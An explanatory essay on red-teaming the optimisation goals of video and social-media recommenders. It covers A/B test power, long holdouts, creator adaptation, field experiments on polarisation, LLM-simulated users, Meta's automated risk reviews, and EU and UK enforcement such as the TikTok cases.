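*AgentX* (2026), an account of AI agents that propose and test changes to an industrial recommender, deals with this by sorting results into tiers. Severe deterioration blocks a change, a moderate signal sends it to a person for review, and some metrics are only monitored. These tiers would suit a risk list well. But AgentX also combines several business objectives into one "exchange" score so that a single bad metric doesn't block a change, which brings back the problem of letting extra minutes of use offset lost sleep. A red team should decide which harms can't be offset by gains elsewhere.

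### How many users a small harm requires

Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) give a widely used rule for the number of users in each group:

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the measurement and δ is the smallest change the test should reliably detect. The 16 comes from accepting a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of size δ. For a yes-or-no measurement with a share p, the variance is p(1 − p). To detect a rise in late sessions from 1.00 to 1.02 per cent, the calculation is:

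n ≈ 16 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.0002² ≈ 4 million

With one session per user, the test needs about 4 million users per group, or 8 million in all. Recording more sessions from the same people helps less than adding new people, because someone who stays up late on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) therefore treats the number of users and the length of the test as separate decisions.

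Larger harms are much easier to detect:

| Rise in late sessions | Users per group |
|---|---|
| 1.00% to 1.02% | 4,000,000 |
| 1.00% to 1.10% | 158,000 |
| 1.00% to 1.50% | 6,300 |

A one-sided test against a limit needs roughly a fifth fewer people, which doesn't help an app with only five million users. The company could instead study people at higher risk. Suppose that among teenagers who already watch late, 10 per cent of sessions run past 1 a.m. The same proportional rise would take that share to 10.2 per cent, which a test with 360,000 teenagers per group could detect. But the test would not measure the effect on people who used to go to bed early.

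The groups also need to be the size the design intended. *Power Analysis Is Essential* (2026) discusses an advertising study that planned an even split but showed one set of adverts 65,495 times and the other 83,331 times, a difference that would almost never happen by chance. On the video app, an uneven split might mean that the new version crashes on old phones, in which case the results would leave out the people who own them and any harm they suffered.

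### What each design can detect

An A/B test gives randomly chosen users the new version and compares them with the rest. Some risks need a different test design.

| Design | Can detect | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline replay: re-ranking recorded feeds with the new formula | Which existing videos gain or lose places | How anyone reacts to the new order |
| Survey | Regret, annoyance, unwanted content | Harms people don't notice |
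| A/B test | Quick changes in viewers' behaviour | Slow harms, creators' adaptation |
| Long holdout: a group kept on the old version for months | Habits, delayed departures | Creators' adaptation |
| Trial in a whole region | Creators' adaptation, effects that spread between users | Small effects |
| Simulated users | Possible chains of events | Whether people would behave the same way |

Replay takes few resources and harms nobody. It is especially useful for studying harm to people who aren't users. A stranger shown in a humiliating clip is in neither group of an A/B test, but the team could collect 200 clips of people in distress and compare how high the old and new formulas rank those clips.

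Replay can't show what people will do next, so companies follow it with live tests. In the deployments that AutoLR describes, engineers combine offline measures of clicks and watch time into one score, and A/B tests then check outcomes such as total consumption time. Both stages could reward a compulsive habit. A survey would add evidence of the values people say they hold. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, studied the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users of X, and describe engagement as at best an indirect proxy for those stated values.

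The case for long holdouts comes from an experiment on sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a week-long campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran in 2022 to get people off the app at night. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a small bonus to these videos' scores for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, until each user had received one of the videos. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

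Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent, and use stayed higher for weeks after the bonus ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the system had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted. When they watched the reminders, the system learned this and recommended more celebrities. The detailed changes in people's feeds fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it by switching the learning off.

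A product team might well have proposed such a reminder as the remedy for lost sleep, and it would have passed a test that counted only how many people watched it. Any change of goal needs a long follow-up, because users generally take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, according to industry experience cited in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). The four-week trial in the video app's original description was therefore too short.

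### Why creators' adaptation escapes an A/B test

Video makers have little reason to adapt to a small trial, and adapting early can even cost them money. Suppose that padding a video raises its maker's income by 20 per cent among viewers on the new goal and lowers it by 5 per cent among viewers on the old one, who get bored and leave. With 1 per cent of viewers in the test, padding changes the maker's income by:

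0.01 × 20% − 0.99 × 5% = −4.75%

After a full launch, the same padding would raise it by 20 per cent. Padding becomes worthwhile only when more than a fifth of viewers are on the new goal, so even a careful test on 1 per cent of viewers would show no padding.

Even if some makers padded their videos early, viewers in both groups would choose from the same longer videos. Much of the harm would then appear in both groups and cancel out in the comparison. A holdout has the same flaw, because its members keep the old ranking but still see the longer videos.

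Economists call it interference when what one group receives affects another. *Reducing Bias from Interference in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz et al., 2020) examines it on Airbnb, using experiments that assign whole clusters, rather than individuals, to one version. A platform could test a feed in a similar way by launching the goal across a country or language community, where local creators depend on local viewers, and measuring how those creators' new videos change.

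Each region counts as only about one observation, however many millions of people live there. With six regions, three on each goal, there are 20 ways to choose the three that get the new goal, so chance alone would make how-to videos lengthen most in exactly those three one time in 20. With only two regions, an election or a heatwave in one of them could explain any difference.

*Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes experiments on social platforms that let outsiders modify parts of the software. Participants stay in their real networks, so researchers can study how effects spread from one person to another. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) evaluates statistical rules for choosing among proposed changes when users affect one another, and one of the rules can select none of them. A launch plan should also allow for selecting none, because a test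 that can't measure a harm gives no reason to think the harm is small.

### Field experiments on the usual predictions

Several recent experiments have tested risks that almost any red team would list for an engagement goal, such as more anger and more hostility between political camps. None started from a red team's list, so they provide evidence on whether the predictions are right but not on how well red teams make them.

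In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli and colleagues collected the top ten tweets from Twitter's engagement ranking for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling somewhat worse about those opponents.

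The researchers expected the ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because they thought pleasant feelings bring people back. They were right only about happiness, as readers reported more of all four emotions. Readers also liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, though they did not prefer the political ones. Anyone who had listed simple misery as the risk would therefore also have been wrong. The study compared the two sets of tweets at a single point in time, so it can't show lasting effects or how writers adapt.

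*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Science*, describes an experiment on X during the 2024 American election campaign. 1,256 users installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a server for re-ordering. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and marked posts that expressed at least four. After three days of normal use, some participants spent a week with these posts pushed far down their feeds, while others saw extra ones.

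Compared with control groups, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness also changed, by about four or five points out of 100, in surveys within the feed but not in the survey at the end.

Many lists of risks would include the prediction that hostile posts spread because they get more engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. They also found no significant change in how much people used the platform or shared posts. The sharing result is weak evidence that there was no effect. People who saw extra hostile posts shared 1.07 per cent of posts, against 0.52 per cent in the control group, and the study was too small to distinguish even this doubling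 from chance.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was larger and lasted six months. Stray, Baker and colleagues held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three entries and added two of their own. They assigned 9,386 people to one of the five methods or to a control group, on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. The methods included promoting posts likely to bridge political divides and adding news from reliable outlets.

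Averaged over all five methods, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less divisive feed did not always reduce use. The experiment found no effect on well-being, empathy for opponents or support for political violence. Even the method that added news did not make people better informed.

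Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly those who were shown extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The replacement goals had drawbacks too, as Stray's earlier work on fixing recommenders would suggest. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a whole platform changed its ranking, since creators would adapt, but their study couldn't test this. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones.

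A holdout that moves existing users off an algorithmic feed can miss effects that appear when users move onto one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to stay on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and shifted towards conservative positions, including becoming 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities. People who moved the other way showed no comparable change. Neither move affected party loyalty or hostility towards the other party, contrary to a common prediction.

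The asymmetry probably arose because people had begun following conservative activists whom the algorithm showed them, and kept following them after it was turned off. If a company launched a goal and later switched some users back to measure its effect, it could find no change and wrongly conclude that the goal was harmless. The holdout therefore has to consist of people who never received the new goal.

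### A guardrail that needed its own red team

Limits can be gamed as well as goals. In *With a Little Help From My Friends*, De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026) examined a recently proposed type of recommender that works much like the constrained goal above. It maximises engagement while keeping the average share of unwanted recommendations below a limit, α. Its only evidence of what is unwanted is viewers pressing "Not Interested".

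The system predicts how likely each viewer is to press the button for each video, and filters out videos above a certain risk. It uses a sample of users to set how strict the filter is, so that the average stays within the limit. When the filter leaves gaps in a feed, the system fills them with videos the viewer has already watched without complaint.

Now suppose that K of the Q users in the sample agree to press the button on videos they don't mind. De Toni and colleagues prove that the share of unwanted videos for everyone else is then at most:

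max(0, α − r × K/(Q + 1))

where r is the share of their own recommendations that the group flags. With a limit of 3 per cent and 1 per cent of users flagging everything, other people's share can be no higher than about 2 per cent. The guarantee gets stronger, which sounds like good news, but the system achieves it by removing videos that people wanted.

A small group can outweigh everyone else because sincere flags are so rare. On the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, viewers flag about 0.002 per cent of videos. If 40 people out of 4,000 each flagged one video in a hundred, they would add 0.01 percentage points to the average flag rate, five times as much as everyone else combined.

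The researchers tried this on Kuaishou's records by adding invented flags to real users' histories. Forty such users, flagging at most 1 per cent of what they saw, could reduce a standard score for the quality of other people's recommendations by up to 20 per cent. When the group flagged 10 per cent, up to 80 per cent of the recommended videos were ones people had seen before. These worst cases assume the group knows the system's hidden risk predictions and flags the videos predicted to be safest. Flagging the most-liked videos, which anyone could do, was much less effective. The group also could not suppress one category of video by flagging it.

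No real campaign took place, and the study covers one platform's data and one design, but it is still a good example of pre-gaming before deployment. The failure it found would be easy to miss because the company's dashboard would show unwanted recommendations falling, and managers might conclude that the feed was safer. A second guardrail on the share of repeated videos would expose the problem. De Toni and colleagues propose setting the filter separately for each person, so that one user's flags no longer control another's feed, and report that this reduces the damage.

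### Simulated users

Creators' adaptation, organised campaigns and slow changes in who follows whom are hard to test on real people before launch. Researchers have therefore started to build small artificial platforms where language models simulate the users.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, gave 500 simulated users personalities based on an American election survey and let them post, repost and follow each other for 10,000 steps. Without elaborate ranking, the users mostly followed others from their own party, and a tenth of them collected at least three quarters of all followers. They then tested six remedies, in stronger forms than a company would probably adopt.

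A chronological feed spread attention more evenly, reducing the most popular user's average follower count from 203 to 56, but it also strengthened the link between extreme views and influence. Promoting posts that showed empathy and reasoning weakened that link and slightly increased contact between parties, but it concentrated attention on fewer posts. These trade-offs are useful additions to a red team's list of risks, though they are still hypotheses. Larooij and Törnberg describe their findings as a starting point rather than definitive conclusions.

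The main evidence that the simulation is realistic is that it reproduced patterns familiar from real platforms. Many different mechanisms could produce those patterns, so a model can match them and still respond wrongly when someone changes the ranking. The link between extreme views and followers was also weak to begin with, at a correlation of 0.11. The simulation did not measure whether users enjoyed the platform, so it can't show whether a remedy would drive them away.

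A stricter check is to compare a simulated intervention with the same intervention on people. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) showed real posts from X to 13,835 simulated users and tried several ways of increasing their engagement with news. They compared the results of one method, adding news to the feed, with those of an earlier experiment on YouTube. For each extra percentage point of news, the share of users' activity devoted to news rose by 1.1 to 1.3 points in the simulation and by 1.4 points among people on YouTube.

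That is encouraging, though one study measured likes, comments, reposts and follows while the other measured viewing. The simulation's most striking result, and its least trustworthy, is that moving two news posts to the top of the feed produced seven times as much engagement with news as placing them at random. The language model received all 40 posts at once as a block of text, whereas a person scrolls, and such models tend to favour certain positions in a long text. In the unaltered feed, 70 per cent of all engagement went to the first three positions. People favour the top of a feed too, but Li and colleagues can't tell how much of their result comes from the model's position bias, and no comparable human study exists.

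The selection of users raises a further doubt. The researchers created 15,000 simulated users and dropped those who never did anything, but a real platform has many silent readers, and a bad goal can harm them as easily as anyone else. Both simulations also relied mainly on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Newer models are far more capable, but they don't necessarily behave more like real users, such as a tired fifteen-year-old.

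Other kinds of artificial user attempt less and so avoid some of these problems. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues ran 323 experiments with scripted accounts that first watched either Democratic or Republican videos. The accounts then recorded more than 280,000 recommendations, which differed systematically between the two groups. Scripted accounts can show what a real system recommends, but not how a person would respond to those recommendations. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to separate what people see from how they react, and discusses its simulated chronological feed alongside Gauthier and colleagues' experiment.

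For the video app, simulation would be most useful where an A/B test is weakest. The team could create 200 simulated video makers, give each one rent to pay and a monthly report on minutes watched, and see whether they pad their videos. If they do, the team has a mechanism to look for in a regional trial. If they don't, padding should stay on the list, because real video makers have more imagination and more at stake. Li and colleagues suggest recording a simulation's predictions before running the human experiment. After a few launches, the company would know which simulated warnings had come true.

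## Who must act on the findings: company reviews and legal duties

A failed test delays a launch only if someone with the power to delay it is willing to. At Facebook and OpenAI, the people who saw a problem had to convince someone more senior, and they failed. A red team's influence therefore depends partly on its position in the company. It also depends on the law, since the European Union and the United Kingdom now require platforms to assess some risks before making major changes.

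### Who can hold up a launch

A company can place the exercise inside the product team, in a separate risk team, or with outsiders.

| Position | Advantage | Weakness | Power over the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the product team | Knows the formula and can change it the same day | The company judges its members partly on what they launch | Has to persuade its own manager |
| Separate risk or integrity team | Loses less if the launch slips | Often hears about a goal late | Can withhold approval, if the company requires it |
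| Outside the company | Can speak more freely | Sees only what the company shows it | None, unless a contract or a regulator provides it |

A separate team lasts only as long as the company funds it. In 2022, Meta disbanded its responsible innovation team, which had looked for the downsides of Meta's products (Taylor, 2022).

A team whose only power is a veto may hesitate to use it over a moderate risk. Smaller powers would help, such as ordering another month of tests or restricting a new goal to adult users. The company behind the invented video app could also decide in advance who may overrule a failed test. For instance, if late-night sessions rise past the limit, the launch might need written agreement from an executive whose bonus does not depend on minutes watched.

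### Red teams that start after the build

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, studied how organisations treat their red teams. They interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with those who did, using the first two interviews to refine their questions. Of the other 15 people, six worked for technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent red-teaming firms and two worked on government projects. The researchers found participants through social networks and personal referrals, spoke to each for 46 minutes on average, and sorted their answers into recurring themes.

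Red-teaming typically began after the software had been built (11 people) or just before its release (four). Fixing a flaw in the basic design at that stage is expensive and delays the product. One team testing an AI weather service found a way to pause the sensors supplying its data. Managers had enjoyed the team's earlier fake disaster reports and considered using them for publicity. But they eventually became furious and ordered the attacks to stop, although the defenders could not fix the flaw.

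Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the defending team should win, to "avoid a lot of potential trouble later on". The testers were also often junior. On one government project, six of them faced 17 senior engineers.

Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance and describe two less obvious problems. Testers who work closely with developers tend to look for faults where the developers would expect them, and some companies aim only to satisfy the regulator. At one social media platform, four testers divided a list of banned keywords among themselves and discussed nothing beyond it. An engineer at an online retailer said the company would "aim to be the second least" compliant in its industry.

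More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience, and the study does not include their managers' side of these disputes. It also has no comparison group of teams that started early, so it can't show that earlier findings get a better reception. The researchers nonetheless recommend red-teaming throughout development, before a company has spent much on a design.

That argument is even stronger for a goal, because changing a proposed reply weight from 5 to 1 requires no rework if nobody has built around it yet. But people don't resist changes only to avoid rework. An executive may have promised investors more engagement, and running the exercise early won't make that promise easier to break.

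The study also gives a reason to combine the positions in the table. Insiders can object while the goal is still a draft, but they may share the developers' blind spots. Two or three outsiders could separately answer the same questions at that stage, before the company has much to lose by acting on their answers.

### Meta gives the first review to AI

Among large platforms, Meta has the best-documented process for reviewing changes to its ranking. Until 2025, human risk assessors had to approve product updates before they reached billions of users. The assessors considered whether an update could violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content.

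In May 2025, Allyn and Bond reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* that, according to internal documents, Meta would soon automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. An AI system would mostly approve changes, including critical updates to the company's algorithms. In the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then verifies that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but no longer by default, and the product team decides when to request a review.

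The assessors may also have lost some formal power. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* cites an earlier report in The Information that privacy teams could lose authority over decisions to delay launches.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts would still handle new and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. However, the documents showed that Meta was considering automation for sensitive areas such as youth risk and the spread of falsehoods. Meta's Rob Sherman described the process more mildly to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, saying that it was for assessments that don't need a "nuanced discussion" and that people would look at any issue the software flagged or did not cover.

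Former employees disagreed about the plan. Zvika Krieger, who directed responsible innovation at Meta until 2022, said product managers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to become experts, because the company judges them on how quickly they launch products. Krieger also said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, thought automation could cut duplicated work, as long as people checked the system.

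Meta then cut jobs in its risk division in October 2025 because technology could now handle routine processes, according to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025), which did not specify how many. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the number at more than 100 and said the teams seemed to be those responsible for complying with a 2019 privacy settlement, in which Facebook paid the US government $5 billion and accepted independent audits until 2039.

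By March 2026, Meta had turned its privacy review into a company-wide "Risk Review". Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI now fills in forms, finds the relevant legal requirements and scans proposals and code for problems before testing begins. In most cases the AI makes a first pass, and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or serious issues. Protti says that this finds risks earlier and leads to better outcomes, but he gives no error rates and does not explain how thoroughly the experts check a typical case or who can stop a launch.

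Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, so even a low error rate in automated reviews could let many flawed changes through. As a hypothetical example, if Meta conducted 20,000 reviews and left 90 per cent to software, people would examine 2,000 changes, about eight each working day. If the software wrongly cleared one in 200 of the other 18,000, 90 flawed changes a year would get through unless an audit caught them.

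A change of goal could easily be one of the 90. Raising a reply weight from 1 to 5 changes one number, collects no new data and adds no button, so a product team could truthfully answer "no" to most questions on a privacy form. To catch it, the questionnaire would have to ask whether the change alters what the system rewards, and a person would have to review every "yes".

### What EU and UK law require

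Allyn and Bond also reported that, as an exception, decisions about products and user data in the EU would remain with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on the largest platforms, while the UK's Online Safety Act covers services of all sizes.

| | Digital Services Act | Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Search services and services where users share content, if they have links to the UK |
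| Which risks | Illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors and well-being, among others | Illegal content and, where children are likely to use the service, content harmful to them |
| When | Every year, and before deploying functionalities likely to have a critical impact on the risks | At the start, and before any significant change to the design or operation |
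| Largest fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

Article 34 of the DSA requires a platform to assess risks, considering factors that include the design of its recommender systems, and to keep the supporting documents for at least three years. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, such as testing and adapting recommenders.

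Neither law requires a red-team exercise, so a platform could write its assessment without inviting anyone to argue against the goal. Recital 90 in the DSA's preamble comes closest. It encourages platforms to test their assumptions with the groups most affected and, where appropriate, to involve users, independent experts and civil society. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself.

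The DSA is more specific about who must act. Article 41 requires a compliance department that is independent of the company's operations, with a head who reports directly to the top management body. The compliance head can therefore warn that body without going through a product manager, but has no veto under the article. The management body must also review the company's approach to risk at least once a year.

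The illegal content code from Ofcom, the UK regulator, includes a measure that resembles a guardrail metric. If a service already tests recommender changes on users and has a significant risk of certain illegal content, the code recommends collecting safety measurements during those tests. Companies may meet their duties in other ways.

Both laws leave out some of what a red team would list. Padded repair guides would probably concern neither regulator. Lost sleep could fall under the DSA, which covers physical and mental well-being, but the British law does not protect an adult who stays up watching harmless videos. It protects children more, because the risk assessment for children must consider features that affect how much they use a service, and the Act gives automatic play as an example.

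The timing rules are also vague when applied to a ranking formula. They don't make clear whether a new weight is a "functionality" or how large a change must be to count as significant. A company that adjusts a weight in small steps, as X has done, could treat every step as too small to require an assessment, and by the next annual review the formula might reward something quite different.

### TikTok Lite

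The EU first enforced the DSA's rule on risk assessment before launch in a case about TikTok Lite's rewards programme. TikTok introduced the app, a smaller version of its main one, in France and Spain in April 2024. The programme gave users points for watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. TikTok said only adults could take part.

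On 17 April, the European Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to provide its risk assessment for the new app. TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April, the Commission opened formal proceedings over the launch and warned that it might order the company to suspend the rewards programme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. In August it made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to replace it with another that would get round the commitment. The Commission then closed the case, 105 days after opening it, without a fine or a finding that TikTok had broken the law.

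Almost any red team would have objected to paying people to watch. The pre-gaming question would also have revealed that people could leave videos playing on their phones with nobody watching. But the case doesn't show whether TikTok's staff had raised such objections, and a rewards programme is an unusually easy target for a regulator. It has a name and a launch date, and the company could remove it without changing the main feed. A change in how the feed values a minute of viewing has none of these features, so a regulator might not know about it.

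### This year's cases

The EU has since turned to TikTok's main app. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026) set out the provisional view that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its personalised recommender could harm users' physical and mental well-being.

The European Commission also rejected TikTok's existing safeguards. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*, the Commission found that users could easily dismiss the time-management tools and that the parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. It wanted TikTok to change its basic design, for example by disabling infinite scroll, adding effective screen-time breaks and adapting the recommender.

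*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The company could face a fine of up to 6 per cent of the worldwide turnover of its parent, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for sales of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

In July, the Commission found that strangers could see minors' accounts, according to McNeil (2026) in *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*. The same report gives a Commission estimate that 7 per cent of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok. An optimisation goal based only on average minutes would hide this heavy use.

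The most important case for recommender goals came on 6 November. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even if that is a stream of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. This is much like the widower's feed in the earlier scenario. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that European officials told journalists they had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender and knew of no similar enforcement action anywhere. One official said the investigation was "addressing a business model".

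TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but the Commission complained that the company had not analysed them properly or introduced suitable safeguards. Isola explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) that the Commission treats these as two separate failures, one of assessment under Article 34 and one of mitigation under Article 35. She adds that the findings have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The company can still examine the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

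Ofcom has focused more on what children see than on how long they watch. Under its children's codes, in force since July 2025, it expects services with risky recommender systems to keep harmful content out of children's feeds.

In the United States, the pressure has come mainly from lawsuits. In late August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 states, the District of Columbia and US territories. The states had accused it of harming children's mental health by deliberately designing Instagram and Facebook to hook them. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI*, writes that the most detailed commitments are about identifying which users are children. Outside auditors will regularly check how well Meta does this, and the agreement sets targets for how often the company may mistake a minor for an adult.

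These commitments resemble guardrail metrics, but they determine who receives the protections without testing whether the protections work. Two months later, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to pass stronger protections for minors online, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

### Six mechanisms to check a list against

Regulators and red teams can both use an existing list from civil society. *Fixing Recommender Systems* (Szymielewicz and Głowacka, 2023) identifies six mechanisms by which recommenders may contribute to systemic risks. Głowacka works for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, and Szymielewicz was advising the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. They wrote the paper with contributions from other digital-rights experts, just before the largest platforms had to submit their first DSA assessments.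 The right-hand column compares the six mechanisms with the watch-time list for the invented video app.

| Mechanism | Closest entry on the watch-time list |
|---|---|
| Spreading content that almost breaks the rules, because it drives engagement | Gripping falsehoods |
| Giving more reach to users who provoke the strongest reactions | None |
| Boosting, protecting or suppressing some users over others | None |
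| Using personal data to personalise content in ways that harm health | A narrower feed |
| Building in addictive features | Lost sleep |
| Using personal data to personalise content in ways that discriminate | None |

Half of the six mechanisms have no counterpart on the watch-time list, so a facilitator could introduce them after the group has finished writing. Someone might then point out that the app ranks videos in a minority language low because it has little data on the people who speak it and so predicts short viewing times. Padded guides and minutes played in empty rooms are on the watch-time list but not among the six mechanisms, which concern harm to the public rather than wasted time or misled advertisers.

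Szymielewicz and Głowacka present the mechanisms as hypotheses, and the evidence for them varies in strength. For example, they cite a Mozilla report in which 71 per cent of the YouTube videos people reported as harmful had come from recommendations. That figure would mean little if recommendations also supplied 71 per cent of everything people watched. A better comparison from the same report is that people were 40 per cent more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for. But people choose what they search for, so they may just be less surprised by the results.

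The briefing also cites research on Facebook in which 1 per cent of accounts produced 35 per cent of the interactions observed on popular public pages and groups. Among 219 frequent commenters, 68 per cent had posted misinformation, spam, bigotry or incitement. But the briefing gives no equivalent figure for people who comment less, so it does not show that the most active users behave worst. It acknowledges that researchers with limited data have struggled to separate the effects of a recommender from ordinary human behaviour.

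Its questions for platforms are more useful for a red team than the six headings, because a company can answer each one with a figure or a description of its code. The questions include whether people stay for less time when they switch to a chronological feed, whether the system distinguishes sharing a post in approval from adding a hostile comment, and how few users account for 10 per cent of all interactions.

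The largest platforms began publishing their DSA assessments in late 2024. If the Commission is right about TikTok's assessment, it differs from the briefing mainly in depth. The TikTok case on addictive design closely matches the fifth row of the table, and the case on rabbit holes closely matches the fourth. TikTok had already identified some of the problems in the rabbit-hole case. A platform can write "repeated exposure to sad content" in an assessment without calculating how many teenagers see 20 such videos in a row, or how much a different formula would reduce that number.

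### Publishing the list, and the fear of court

Outsiders can check such an assessment only if they can see how the company reached it. Szymielewicz and Głowacka want platforms to give regulators, independent researchers and auditors technical details, including the data each model uses and what it optimises for. If companies also published their risk lists, small companies could learn from large ones' mistakes, and creators or parents could point out missing risks.

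Companies have reasons to refuse, since a list could reveal a planned product to rivals and teach creators how to game it. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research showing that companies also have strong incentives to hide red-team results that could damage their reputation.

Lawyers also worry that a written warning can prove the company knew about a danger. Law360's *Facebook's Notes System Better Handles Misinfo, Exec Says* reported that this September, a lawyer in New Mexico questioned Meta's chief product officer before a jury about an email in which Mark Zuckerberg supposedly envisioned "tricking" users into posting publicly. A red team's list of risks could also come up in court. Staff who expect this may write vaguer warnings, such as "possible well-being concerns" instead of "children will watch until 2 a.m."

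A company also takes a risk by not writing down the harms its products may cause. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for lying to the public about data privacy, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The case was not about feeds. A list of risks would have made such statements easier to disprove, but it could also have warned the people who wrote them. In the EU, Article 34 requires very large platforms to produce a risk assessment and supporting documents, so they cannot lawfully leave their risks unrecorded.

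Some American companies may run the exercise through their lawyers, because attorney–client privilege can keep requests for legal advice out of court. But privilege does not normally protect the underlying facts, and a list of findings that only lawyers can read does little to help the engineers who have to change the formula.

A company protects itself better by recording what it did about each risk. An entry that says only "lost sleep" looks bad in court if teenagers later stay up late. It looks much better followed by "tested on eight million users, no rise above the limit, next check in June". The record would still hurt a company that found a serious harm and launched anyway, but the fault would then lie with the decision to launch.

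The DSA already offers a compromise in Article 42, which requires very large platforms to give regulators their full assessment and audit reports and publish a version without confidential information. A company could do the same with a red team's list. The public version would state each risk, whom it affects, how it was measured and what was decided, but leave out the exact weights and any method of gaming the system that the company had not yet blocked. An outside auditor could compare the two versions to check that the company had not removed a risk merely because it was embarrassing.
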